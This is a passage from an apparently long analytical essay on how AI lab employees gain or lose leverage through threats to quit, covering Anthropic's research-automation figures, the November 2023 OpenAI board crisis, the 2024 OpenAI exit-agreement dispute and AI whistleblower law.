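Threats from staff on opposite sides also offset each other. Suppose leaving costs a researcher $2 million, and at that cost 32 would quit if the lab released its model early and eight would quit if it waited. Each departure costs the lab $20 million, so releasing early costs it $640 million. Waiting costs it $160 million in departures plus the $500 million the early release was worth, or $660 million, so the lab releases the model. The smaller group prevails because the lab already wanted to release early. When a lab's leaders want to move fast, researchers who want caution therefore need a large majority among those willing to leave.

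Demands for money are much easier to win than demands about releases. If one researcher will leave without an extra $5 million, the lab pays, because losing that person would cost it $20 million. If the same researcher objected to a release, at least 25 others would need to join the threat. This may be why labs raise pay so quickly when rivals make offers, as OpenAI did in 2025, while examples of staff delaying a release by threatening to leave are much harder to find.

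### What happens as AI does more of the research

The cost of losing a researcher will probably change as AI systems take over parts of the work. If AI could do enough of a departed researcher's work to cut the lab's loss from $20 million to $12 million, the forty objectors would lose their power over the release, just as they would under a noncompete.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research. In September 2026 it announced that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The figures use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" means level 4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person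 supervises. Over 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher, and none was at level 5.

These figures are a poor guide to how easily Anthropic could do without its staff. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, had Claude investigate how people carried them out, and had separate Claude models grade the degree of automation. Claude models were therefore judging Claude's own contribution. Tasks that leave a written record may also be easier to automate than the conversations in which researchers decide what to try next. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of value, since one researcher can save a lot of work by ruling out a bad direction early.

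METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers told them that AI was mainly helping people rather than making advances by itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

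Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and one person's gains do not necessarily speed up the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May, partly because its sample was too small.

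Even if the figures are accurate, AI may for a while make each remaining researcher harder to replace, because when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. By June 2026 Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic that month described one possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, with humans still setting the direction. If losing one of those 100 cost the lab $50 million, a threat by 11 of them would be enough to stop the $500 million release, and 11 people can reach an agreement much more easily than 26. But the lab would have good reason to choose the 100 for their loyalty.

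The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is stronger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. That would come closer to measuring how much a lab depends on its staff, but it would still be an average, and losing a particular person may do far more harm than average. Anthropic can probably make a better estimate. According to a list of evidence quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it gave METR data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for which advances. Leaders with such records have a fair idea which researchers they could do without, while the researchers may have to guess.

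If researchers become easier to replace, a lab can also wait. It can agree to delay a release while each departure costs it $20 million, then go ahead with the release when each costs $12 million and the same forty people can no longer stop it. Researchers who expect this have reason to use their influence early and to ask for something harder to take back than a delay, such as a contractual right for outside evaluators to inspect the lab's models.

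## The November 2023 letter at OpenAI

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI. Its board owed a duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to the investors in the charity's commercial subsidiary. Microsoft, the biggest investor, had pledged up to $13 billion and supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman. It reinstated him five days later, after almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave.

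Journalists covered those days closely but relied mostly on unnamed people who wanted one side to win. Better evidence has since come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and accuses its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, several people involved in the events described them under oath. They had reputations and sometimes a great deal of money to protect, but they had to answer questions from the other side's lawyers.

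### Five days

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year and spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a memo to the board he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

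On Friday 17 November Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, without giving details. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned. Two leading researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also resigned, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

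Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spent the weekend with other investors trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. The directors considered other plans, including a merger with Anthropic that might have made Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner thought the merger worth considering among a set of difficult options, according to trial notes by The Verge's Field and Lopatto (2026). On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring the two men back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch who had long argued for more caution with AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

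The staff's letter appeared that Monday, 20 November, and by the evening nearly everyone had signed it, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The other three directors held out that day. Talks continued, and on Wednesday the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Larry Summers, a former American Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman. In a public message on 30 November, Taylor (2023) wrote that the new board would focus on stabilising the company, adding directors and improving governance.

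### The wording and the numbers

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", which commits nobody to resigning. They then wrote that they would "take this step imminently" unless every director resigned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the passage. The second statement sounds much firmer, but it sets no date. This vagueness probably helped the organisers. Undecided employees could sign in good faith, which lengthened the list, and the directors could not tell from it how many had decided to go.

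The staff got most of what they asked for. Altman and Brockman returned and three of the four directors left, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and Summers joined the board instead of Hurd.

Published counts of the signatures range from about 500 to 747 because the list grew throughout Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher gave an early figure of 505, which Tech Monitor repeated. Fox Business reporters, who had a copy of the letter, reported more than 500 in *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Vance, Ludlow and Savov counted about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, and the New York Times then reported 700, according to Mobile World Live. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* gives the highest figure, 747 by the end of Monday, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the letter.

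The reports also differ on the number of employees. Swisher gave 700, while the others gave 770. The 505 signatures she reported are 72% of 700 and 66% of 770. If 770 is right, support grew from two-thirds of the staff to 97% in a day, and only 23 people did not sign.

### Why the directors could believe the threat

Microsoft removed most of the usual uncertainty about quitting together for OpenAI's staff, such as where they would go, whether their colleagues would come too and what they would lose. Staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, confirmed this publicly, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal the company had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them, as The American Bazaar reported.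 Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its supercomputers, so staff who moved there could have continued much of the same work under the same boss.

Nadella made the offer to protect Microsoft. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), he did not want Altman to found a separate company or recruiters to hire away the employees.

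Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about the best way to pursue the charity's mission and made the staff's threat much more credible. Her reference to the mission may explain why the threat worked on directors who had no duty to make money. The signatories complained that the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that Toner said something to that effect. Directors who think this way have little reason to fear a collapse. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would keep building the same technology without a charity in control, which by the directors' own standards was arguably worse than having Altman back.

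The letter's main demand was also simple enough for people with very different motives to support. Some presumably admired Altman, some wanted to sell their shares, and others feared that the company would collapse. Even some people who thought badly of him signed. Murati, who signed, testified in 2026 that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, also signed, and testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

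Because employees signed in public, each could see that others were ready to act. This solved the problem in the model of forty objectors, where each person waits for the rest. Around the time of the letter, many employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The Guardian reported that one researcher wrote there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" without Altman and Brockman.

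Many employees also stood to make money by selling their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer for the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive had not yet wired the money and was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited in the South China Morning Post. Investors had also planned a second tender for early 2024, which would have let early backers sell. Private sellers had recently been offering blocks of shares at prices that valued the company at over $100 billion, but that market dried up on the Friday of the dismissal. A typical employee's equity package was worth about $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises AI news.

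Employees who expect to sell shares soon normally have a reason to stay in their jobs. At OpenAI, the planned tender instead gave them a reason to sign the letter, because the sale depended on Altman. An employee hoping to sell $500,000 of shares would probably get the cash if Altman returned. If he did not, the sale would probably fall through, whether the employee resigned or stayed to work for Shear. Because the tender gave employees no reason to stay under Shear, it made their threat to quit more believable. But their financial interest in Altman's return also makes the signatures poor evidence of what they thought of his conduct.

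In the model, each of the forty objectors had the same amount to lose by leaving, however many others left. At OpenAI, employees had less to lose as more of them signed the letter, because shares in a company without its staff would be worth very little. An employee who would have been happy to stay at a healthy OpenAI had good reason to leave one that everyone else was leaving. Anyone who left would also have faced the company's exit terms, which became public only in 2024.

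### Whether the staff would have gone

In December 2023 Business Insider reported that the threat to join Microsoft had been largely a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), Wccftech and Best of AI all drew on that report, so they add little evidence. Current and former employees told Business Insider that they thought Microsoft was bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving there. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and some doubted that it would. Some employees also felt pressure to sign. They spoke after Altman's return, when they could say without risk that they had never wanted to leave, and saying so might please their employer.

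Signatories who were reluctant to work for Microsoft might still have left rather than work under Shear. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and an investor in OpenAI said that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff. Altman might also have founded the new company that Nadella feared, which many signatories would probably have preferred to Microsoft. Some may therefore have been serious about leaving even if they didn't intend to go where they said they would.

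The directors didn't need to believe that all 747 signatories would quit to take the threat seriously. If a third of them had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, and the best researchers, who had the most offers, would probably have been among the first to go. Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor had already resigned without waiting for others to join them.

The pressure to sign makes the later signatures less informative than the early ones. Once most of the company had signed and Altman's return seemed possible, he would have found it easy to notice a missing name if he came back. Some of the last 240 people may have signed for that reason alone. The first 505 took more of a risk, though many were following executives who had also signed.

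On Monday the directors were prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations. They never did, so nobody knows how many would have quit. In the model, a lab whose leaders underestimated its objectors lost 32 people. OpenAI's directors may have made the opposite mistake and given in to a partly empty threat, but it would have been reckless to assume that given what they knew at the time.

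### What else pushed the directors

The investors could put pressure on the board without help from the staff. Some considered writing down the value of their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and others explored legal action. But OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity partly to withstand this kind of pressure, and McCauley testified that it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Lobbying alone had failed by Sunday night, when the board appointed Shear after two days of lobbying by investors and Microsoft, though the talk of a lawsuit on Monday may have worried the directors more.

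Microsoft's control of computing power is harder to dismiss. Sutskever testified that without funding "there is no big computer", and most of the funding came from Microsoft. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's commercial arm and had effective approval rights over major transactions, according to GeekWire. He added that Microsoft had never refused a request. Microsoft did not have to threaten to cut off computing power for the directors to understand that they would struggle to train a new frontier model against its wishes, even if they kept every employee.

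The board also did a poor job of explaining itself. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The signatories complained that the board had never given them written evidence despite many requests, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them that there had been an "evil coup".

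Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the directors had published his memo, or even a summary of it, some employees would probably not have signed. But Murati knew much of what was in it and signed anyway, so publishing it might not have changed many minds.

After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four directors still opposed Altman's return, but they had lost the colleague who had made the case for the dismissal and was by far the most respected scientist on the board. His shares would also have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that they were worth about $7 billion by 2026, though he has testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. He described his reversal as a "Hail Mary" to save OpenAI from the instability that the dismissal had caused,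 and staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his mind. His reversal therefore looks more like part of how the staff's threat worked than a separate cause.

We can't tell from a single case whether the outcome would have been the same without Microsoft or without the letter. The order of events helps a little. The investors' lobbying had failed by Sunday, but the job offers, the letter and Sutskever's reversal all came within about a day of one another. The board held out through Monday, so the letter didn't work immediately either.

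Toner's testimony is the most direct evidence, because she was one of the three directors who held out. She said that both the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer contributed to the outcome. But she was testifying in a case partly about Microsoft's influence, and she had some reason to prefer an account in which a powerful company defeated the board to one in which the board blundered. D'Angelo, who kept his seat, may have given way for other reasons. If Nadella had backed the directors, the staff would have had no single employer to move to together and probably no tender offer to save, so their letter would have been a much weaker threat.

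### A check on the board, or the loss of one

On one reading, the staff corrected a board that had mishandled its power. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without hearing his side or Brockman's, and did not consult Microsoft, other investors or customers, as Toner acknowledged. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The staff stood to lose their jobs and savings if the company collapsed, and they had no vote and no quick way to stop it other than threatening to quit. Altman testified that he believes he is an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

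On the other reading, the staff helped remove the board that was meant to check the company. Altman's chief scientist and chief technology officer had also complained about him, and both repeated their complaints under oath more than two years later. An oversight board that cannot dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts has very little power left. Microsoft's conditions for Altman's return were much like the staff's. According to people familiar with its thinking, it wanted the directors to resign and the governance to change so that such an upheaval could never happen again.

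The choice of new directors supports this second reading. Nadella acknowledged internal communications in which he vetoed some candidates and approved others. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor replied in his testimony that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, and that the charity still controls the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

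The first reading is a fair account of how the board lost, and the second better describes the result, since Altman's critics lost their seats and the settlement gave staff no say in later decisions. It is less clear that the letter made OpenAI less cautious. The board dismissed Altman over candour and oversight, not over a particular release, although he had also clashed with Sutskever about how fast to develop and commercialise the technology. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which researched how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. That might have happened under the old board too, though it would probably have asked more questions.

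The case is good evidence that a threat to quit can reverse, within days, a decision by people with full legal authority to make it, but poor evidence that researchers could reverse an executive team's decision. OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back, many of their managers also signed the letter, his return was in their own financial interest, and the company's largest investor supported it. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable release would probably have most of these people and interests against them. They would also need another employer willing to hire them all and then move more slowly than the lab they had left, and a company in Microsoft's position would have little reason to offer that.

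## The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's leaving agreements

OpenAI employees who had carried out their November 2023 threat to quit would have faced a leaving agreement. Hardly anyone outside the company knew its terms until 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for Vox that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and never to admit that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised, dropped the terms and released most of the people who had signed them.

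Piper relied partly on unnamed former employees, but she also obtained the contracts and published the most important ones, which show in detail how a company can keep critics quiet after they leave.

### How the documents worked

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a holding company called Aestas. Under the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. Many employers ask for such a release, but at OpenAI, leavers who did not sign lost all their units, including the vested ones.

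The 60-day rule covered only legal claims, not criticism. The promise of silence was in the General Release that leavers received (OpenAI, 2024). In paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise has no end date. It also protects the company's officers and directors, so a former employee could not safely criticise Altman either. The same paragraph forbids interfering with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors, which might cover advising a friend not to take a job there.

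Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Under paragraph 11, an employee who broke either promise would owe damages, and OpenAI could take back whatever it had given in exchange for the signature. According to paragraph 1, this was only the vested equity the employee had already earned.

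Paragraph 24 made the form void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox found two cases where former employees had a week to decide and asked for more time. A company representative told one that the agreement required a signature within seven days. The other was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book". But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

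Most people signed. After one former employee refused the first form and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that he might lose his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This could have left him unable to turn his units into cash for years. The Aestas agreement let the company choose who could sell in a tender. It also let the company buy out a former employee's units at any time, at what it called fair market value, and cancel the units of anyone it removed because it had decided in good faith that their membership would harm its interests.

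### Why Kokotajlo refused and others signed

Daniel Kokotajlo did policy research at OpenAI for about two years, mostly forecasting how AI would develop and planning for systems as capable as people. He left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle such systems responsibly. He refused to sign the release, although he was not yet sure what he wanted to say about the company. At the time he estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, including that equity. His refusal preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to keep its secrets under the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

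In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo explained why he thought others had signed. Some friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole document. The warning that they would lose their equity if they did not sign was near the top, and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. Others probably assumed such terms were standard. He and his wife nearly accepted the argument that he could sign and criticise the company anyway, because OpenAI would never dare to sue him. He also thought the money mattered less to him than to other people, since he already had plenty and expected AI to transform the world by the end of the decade.

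Patel suggested that OpenAI's threat had been an obvious bluff, because the company would have to back down as soon as anyone told a journalist. In hindsight this seems right. Cancelling a researcher's savings would have invited a lawsuit and exposed the secret, and OpenAI says it never did so. But each person had to decide alone, within a week, and nobody who had signed could legally describe the experience, so a leaver could not learn how the company treated people who refused. Objectors who wait for one another before quitting have the same problem, and OpenAI's terms made it worse by forbidding them to share what they knew. Kokotajlo said he had been more afraid than he needed to be, particularly of breaking the law by accident.

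As Kokotajlo understood it, his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner had turned down a different deal shortly before. Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year, so none of his equity had vested, and the company offered to let it vest if he signed. That is closer to the normal practice of paying for silence. The two offers may look much the same to the person leaving, since speaking freely costs the same amount of money either way, but they are very different for the company. Buying the silence of 100 people for $2 million each would cost $200 million, so a company that had to pay would probably do so only for those it feared most. OpenAI's threat cost it nothing, so it could use the terms on everyone.

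### From 17 to 23 May

OpenAI did not comment before Piper's first report appeared. Afterwards a spokesperson told her the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday 18 May Altman posted an apology. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity but said the company had never used it. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

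The signatures on the documents, which Vox published on Wednesday 22 May, make it harder to believe that Altman did not know about the clause. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023, Kwon had signed the exit letter that warned leavers about the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew. His signature alone is weak evidence of that, because the clause is on page 51 of a long legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. The case against Lightcap is stronger, because the first numbered paragraph of the release he signed gives the equity as its only payment. When Piper asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

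Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told employees that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. On Thursday 23 May, it told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It also promised not to enforce the nondisparagement terms or the terms against recruiting its staff, according to CNBC.

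OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement agreements unless the agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Mutual agreements are fairer, but the people most likely to have negotiated them are senior employees with lawyers, whose views of the company would be among the most informative.

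Kokotajlo kept his equity. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the scale of the reaction had surprised him.

### Silent departures and the check

The clauses probably did little to stop people from leaving, because few knew about them beforehand. But they gave people who had decided to leave a reason to do so quietly, since explaining why they left could cost them most of their savings.

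The model of the forty objectors can include this. Leaving costs each of them $2 million, and 32 would quit over an early release worth $500 million to the lab. Suppose all 32 would move to universities or charities, so that each quiet departure costs the lab $12 million, and that a public explanation adds another $8 million by alarming regulators or putting off recruits. If everyone is free to speak, the lab would lose $640 million, so it drops the early release.

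Now suppose that each objector also has $5 million of vested equity, which they lose if they speak out. Leaving and speaking out would then cost $7 million, and only 12 people would give up that much. If those 12 speak out and the other 20 leave quietly, the lab loses $240 million from each group, or $480 million in all, and releases the model. The same 32 people resign with or without the clause, but with it their threat fails because most of them leave quietly.

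When leavers stay silent, the colleagues who remain also have to guess why they left, like the managers in Hirschman's account. If several safety researchers resign and thank everyone warmly, their colleagues may conclude that nothing is wrong. The secrecy clause made this mistake easier, because colleagues might not know that the leavers had signed away the right to complain. When Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left in May 2024, his first public explanation was "I resigned". Outsiders could only speculate about his reasons until he gave them a few days later.

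The agreements may also have affected the events of November 2023. Any former employee who had signed the release and knew of examples of the lack of candour the board alleged would have risked their equity by telling a journalist. Nobody knows how many such people there were, or whether their evidence would have persuaded any of the 747 signatories not to sign. But the staff were judging the board's decision when many former colleagues could not safely comment.

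### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI said it was already changing the documents. According to Kwon's message, the team noticed the problem around mid-April, about when Kokotajlo refused to sign, so his refusal may have led to the discovery. But if the team did notice it then, the company did not tell the public or the former employees for a month. Altman apologised about a day after Piper's first report, and five days later the company released most of those who had signed. Publication at least sped up the change, and OpenAI might otherwise have corrected the form without telling the people who had already signed it.

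Bad press was especially damaging to OpenAI that week. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, OpenAI had disbanded their team, and the actor Scarlett Johansson had accused the company of giving ChatGPT a voice like hers. Fortune (2024) listed these complaints along with a report that OpenAI had not given the safety team the computing power it had promised. With so many accusations at once, the company had good reason to settle the dispute over its leaving agreements, the only one it could settle with a letter.

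There is also evidence that staff put pressure on the company. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside it, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some employees resented the link between criticism and their shares. Three senior executives answered questions about the issue in person, and current staff learned of the new policy a day before the former employees it released. Kokotajlo, who had left by then, gave the employees much of the credit when he spoke to Patel. But none of the reports mentions anyone threatening to quit, so this pressure was at most an unspoken threat.

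OpenAI's executives could see the danger to recruiting even without a threat to quit. Nearly all of the company's employees had equity, and most of their expected pay came from it. If a recruit thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would one day cancel or freeze a $2 million package, the offer would be worth $200,000 less, and a rival could hire the recruit with a smaller one. The clause did not reduce the value of OpenAI's offers while it was secret, but publicity meant that a clause used to keep a small number of critics quiet now threatened to reduce the value of every offer. Pressure from the press and from staff therefore reinforced each other, because employees learned about a risk to their own savings from a news investigation.

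Legal risk may also have mattered, though there is less sign of it in those six days. Contracts generally require each side to give something, and OpenAI had offered departing employees only what they already owned. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always depended on a release, but the Aestas agreement required a release of legal claims, not a promise never to criticize the company, so a former employee would have had a reasonable case. If OpenAI expected to lose such a case, it would have preferred to give way before anyone sued.

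These causes cannot be separated on the evidence, because Piper's second report, the staff meeting and the change of policy all came on the same day. Staff pressure probably mattered a good deal, but the case fits the pattern in which labs concede most easily over money. Almost everyone at the company supported the demand, and meeting it cost OpenAI very little.

It also left OpenAI with some of its power over former staff. On 22 May a spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which does not rule out treating them differently according to what they have signed or said. Vox pointed out that the company had not promised never to exclude its critics from tenders. OpenAI's buyback in 2026 did include former employees, and there is no report of it excluding anyone for criticism. But former employees whose wealth is tied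 up in shares they cannot yet sell still have a reason to avoid criticising the company, even without a clause that forbids it. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his vested equity. He could not yet sell it, and it made up a huge part of his net worth.

### From "Right to Warn" to whistleblower law

The release of May 2024 freed people to give their opinions of OpenAI, but not to disclose confidential information. The form's definition of such information was very wide and included staffing, practices, contract provisions and even "philosophies". On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. Kokotajlo, one of the seven who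 did, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

The signatories asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate by withholding vested pay. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

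In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. The commission pays such rewards, and its rules bar companies from obstructing people who want to contact it.

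The 2024 release supports this complaint only in part. It expressly allows former employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But they must promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department if a court or agency orders them to speak, and they give up any further money from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. They also waive any recovery if an agency pursues a claim on their behalf. A careful lawyer might conclude that these terms don't affect a reward paid by the commission itself, but a former employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer might well think they do. The complaint also covered other agreements, including those that employees signed when they joined.

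Kokotajlo later published four proposals in *Time* with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One proposal was to give whistleblowers roughly the legal protection that SB 1047 would have given them. Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about much else in AI policy, which suggests that this part of the bill was among its least controversial.

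California adopted a version of it in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Since January 2026 the law has forbidden frontier developers to use contracts or policies to prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or to punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to their directors every quarter.

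SB 53 covers less than the signatories of the June 2024 letter had asked for. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher on another team who notices something alarming may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can deal with the problem, but not statements to the press. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so it offers little help to a researcher who thinks that a release is merely rushed.

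In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would go further in some respects. It would protect current and former workers who report dangers from AI to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, and stop companies from making people waive that protection by contract. Like SB 53, it mainly covers reports to people in authority, and would not give researchers a general right to resign and criticise a lab in public.

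Such laws make it safer to object without quitting, so staff can put pressure on a lab even if they are easy to replace. If a lab brought back terms like OpenAI's, these laws would not free staff who quit in protest to criticize it publicly. Kokotajlo thought legal permission would still matter to many people. He told Patel that some researchers would go to the government if the law simply allowed it, even without a guarantee against retaliation.

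## Resignations in protest and moves to rival labs

Researchers who have resigned have little leverage left, because reversing the disputed decision would rarely bring them back. Their departure can change the lab's conduct only if it embarrasses the company or convinces its leaders that others will follow. Several researchers have left frontier labs and said why, and the labs have responded in very different ways.

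### From Anthropic's founding to early 2026

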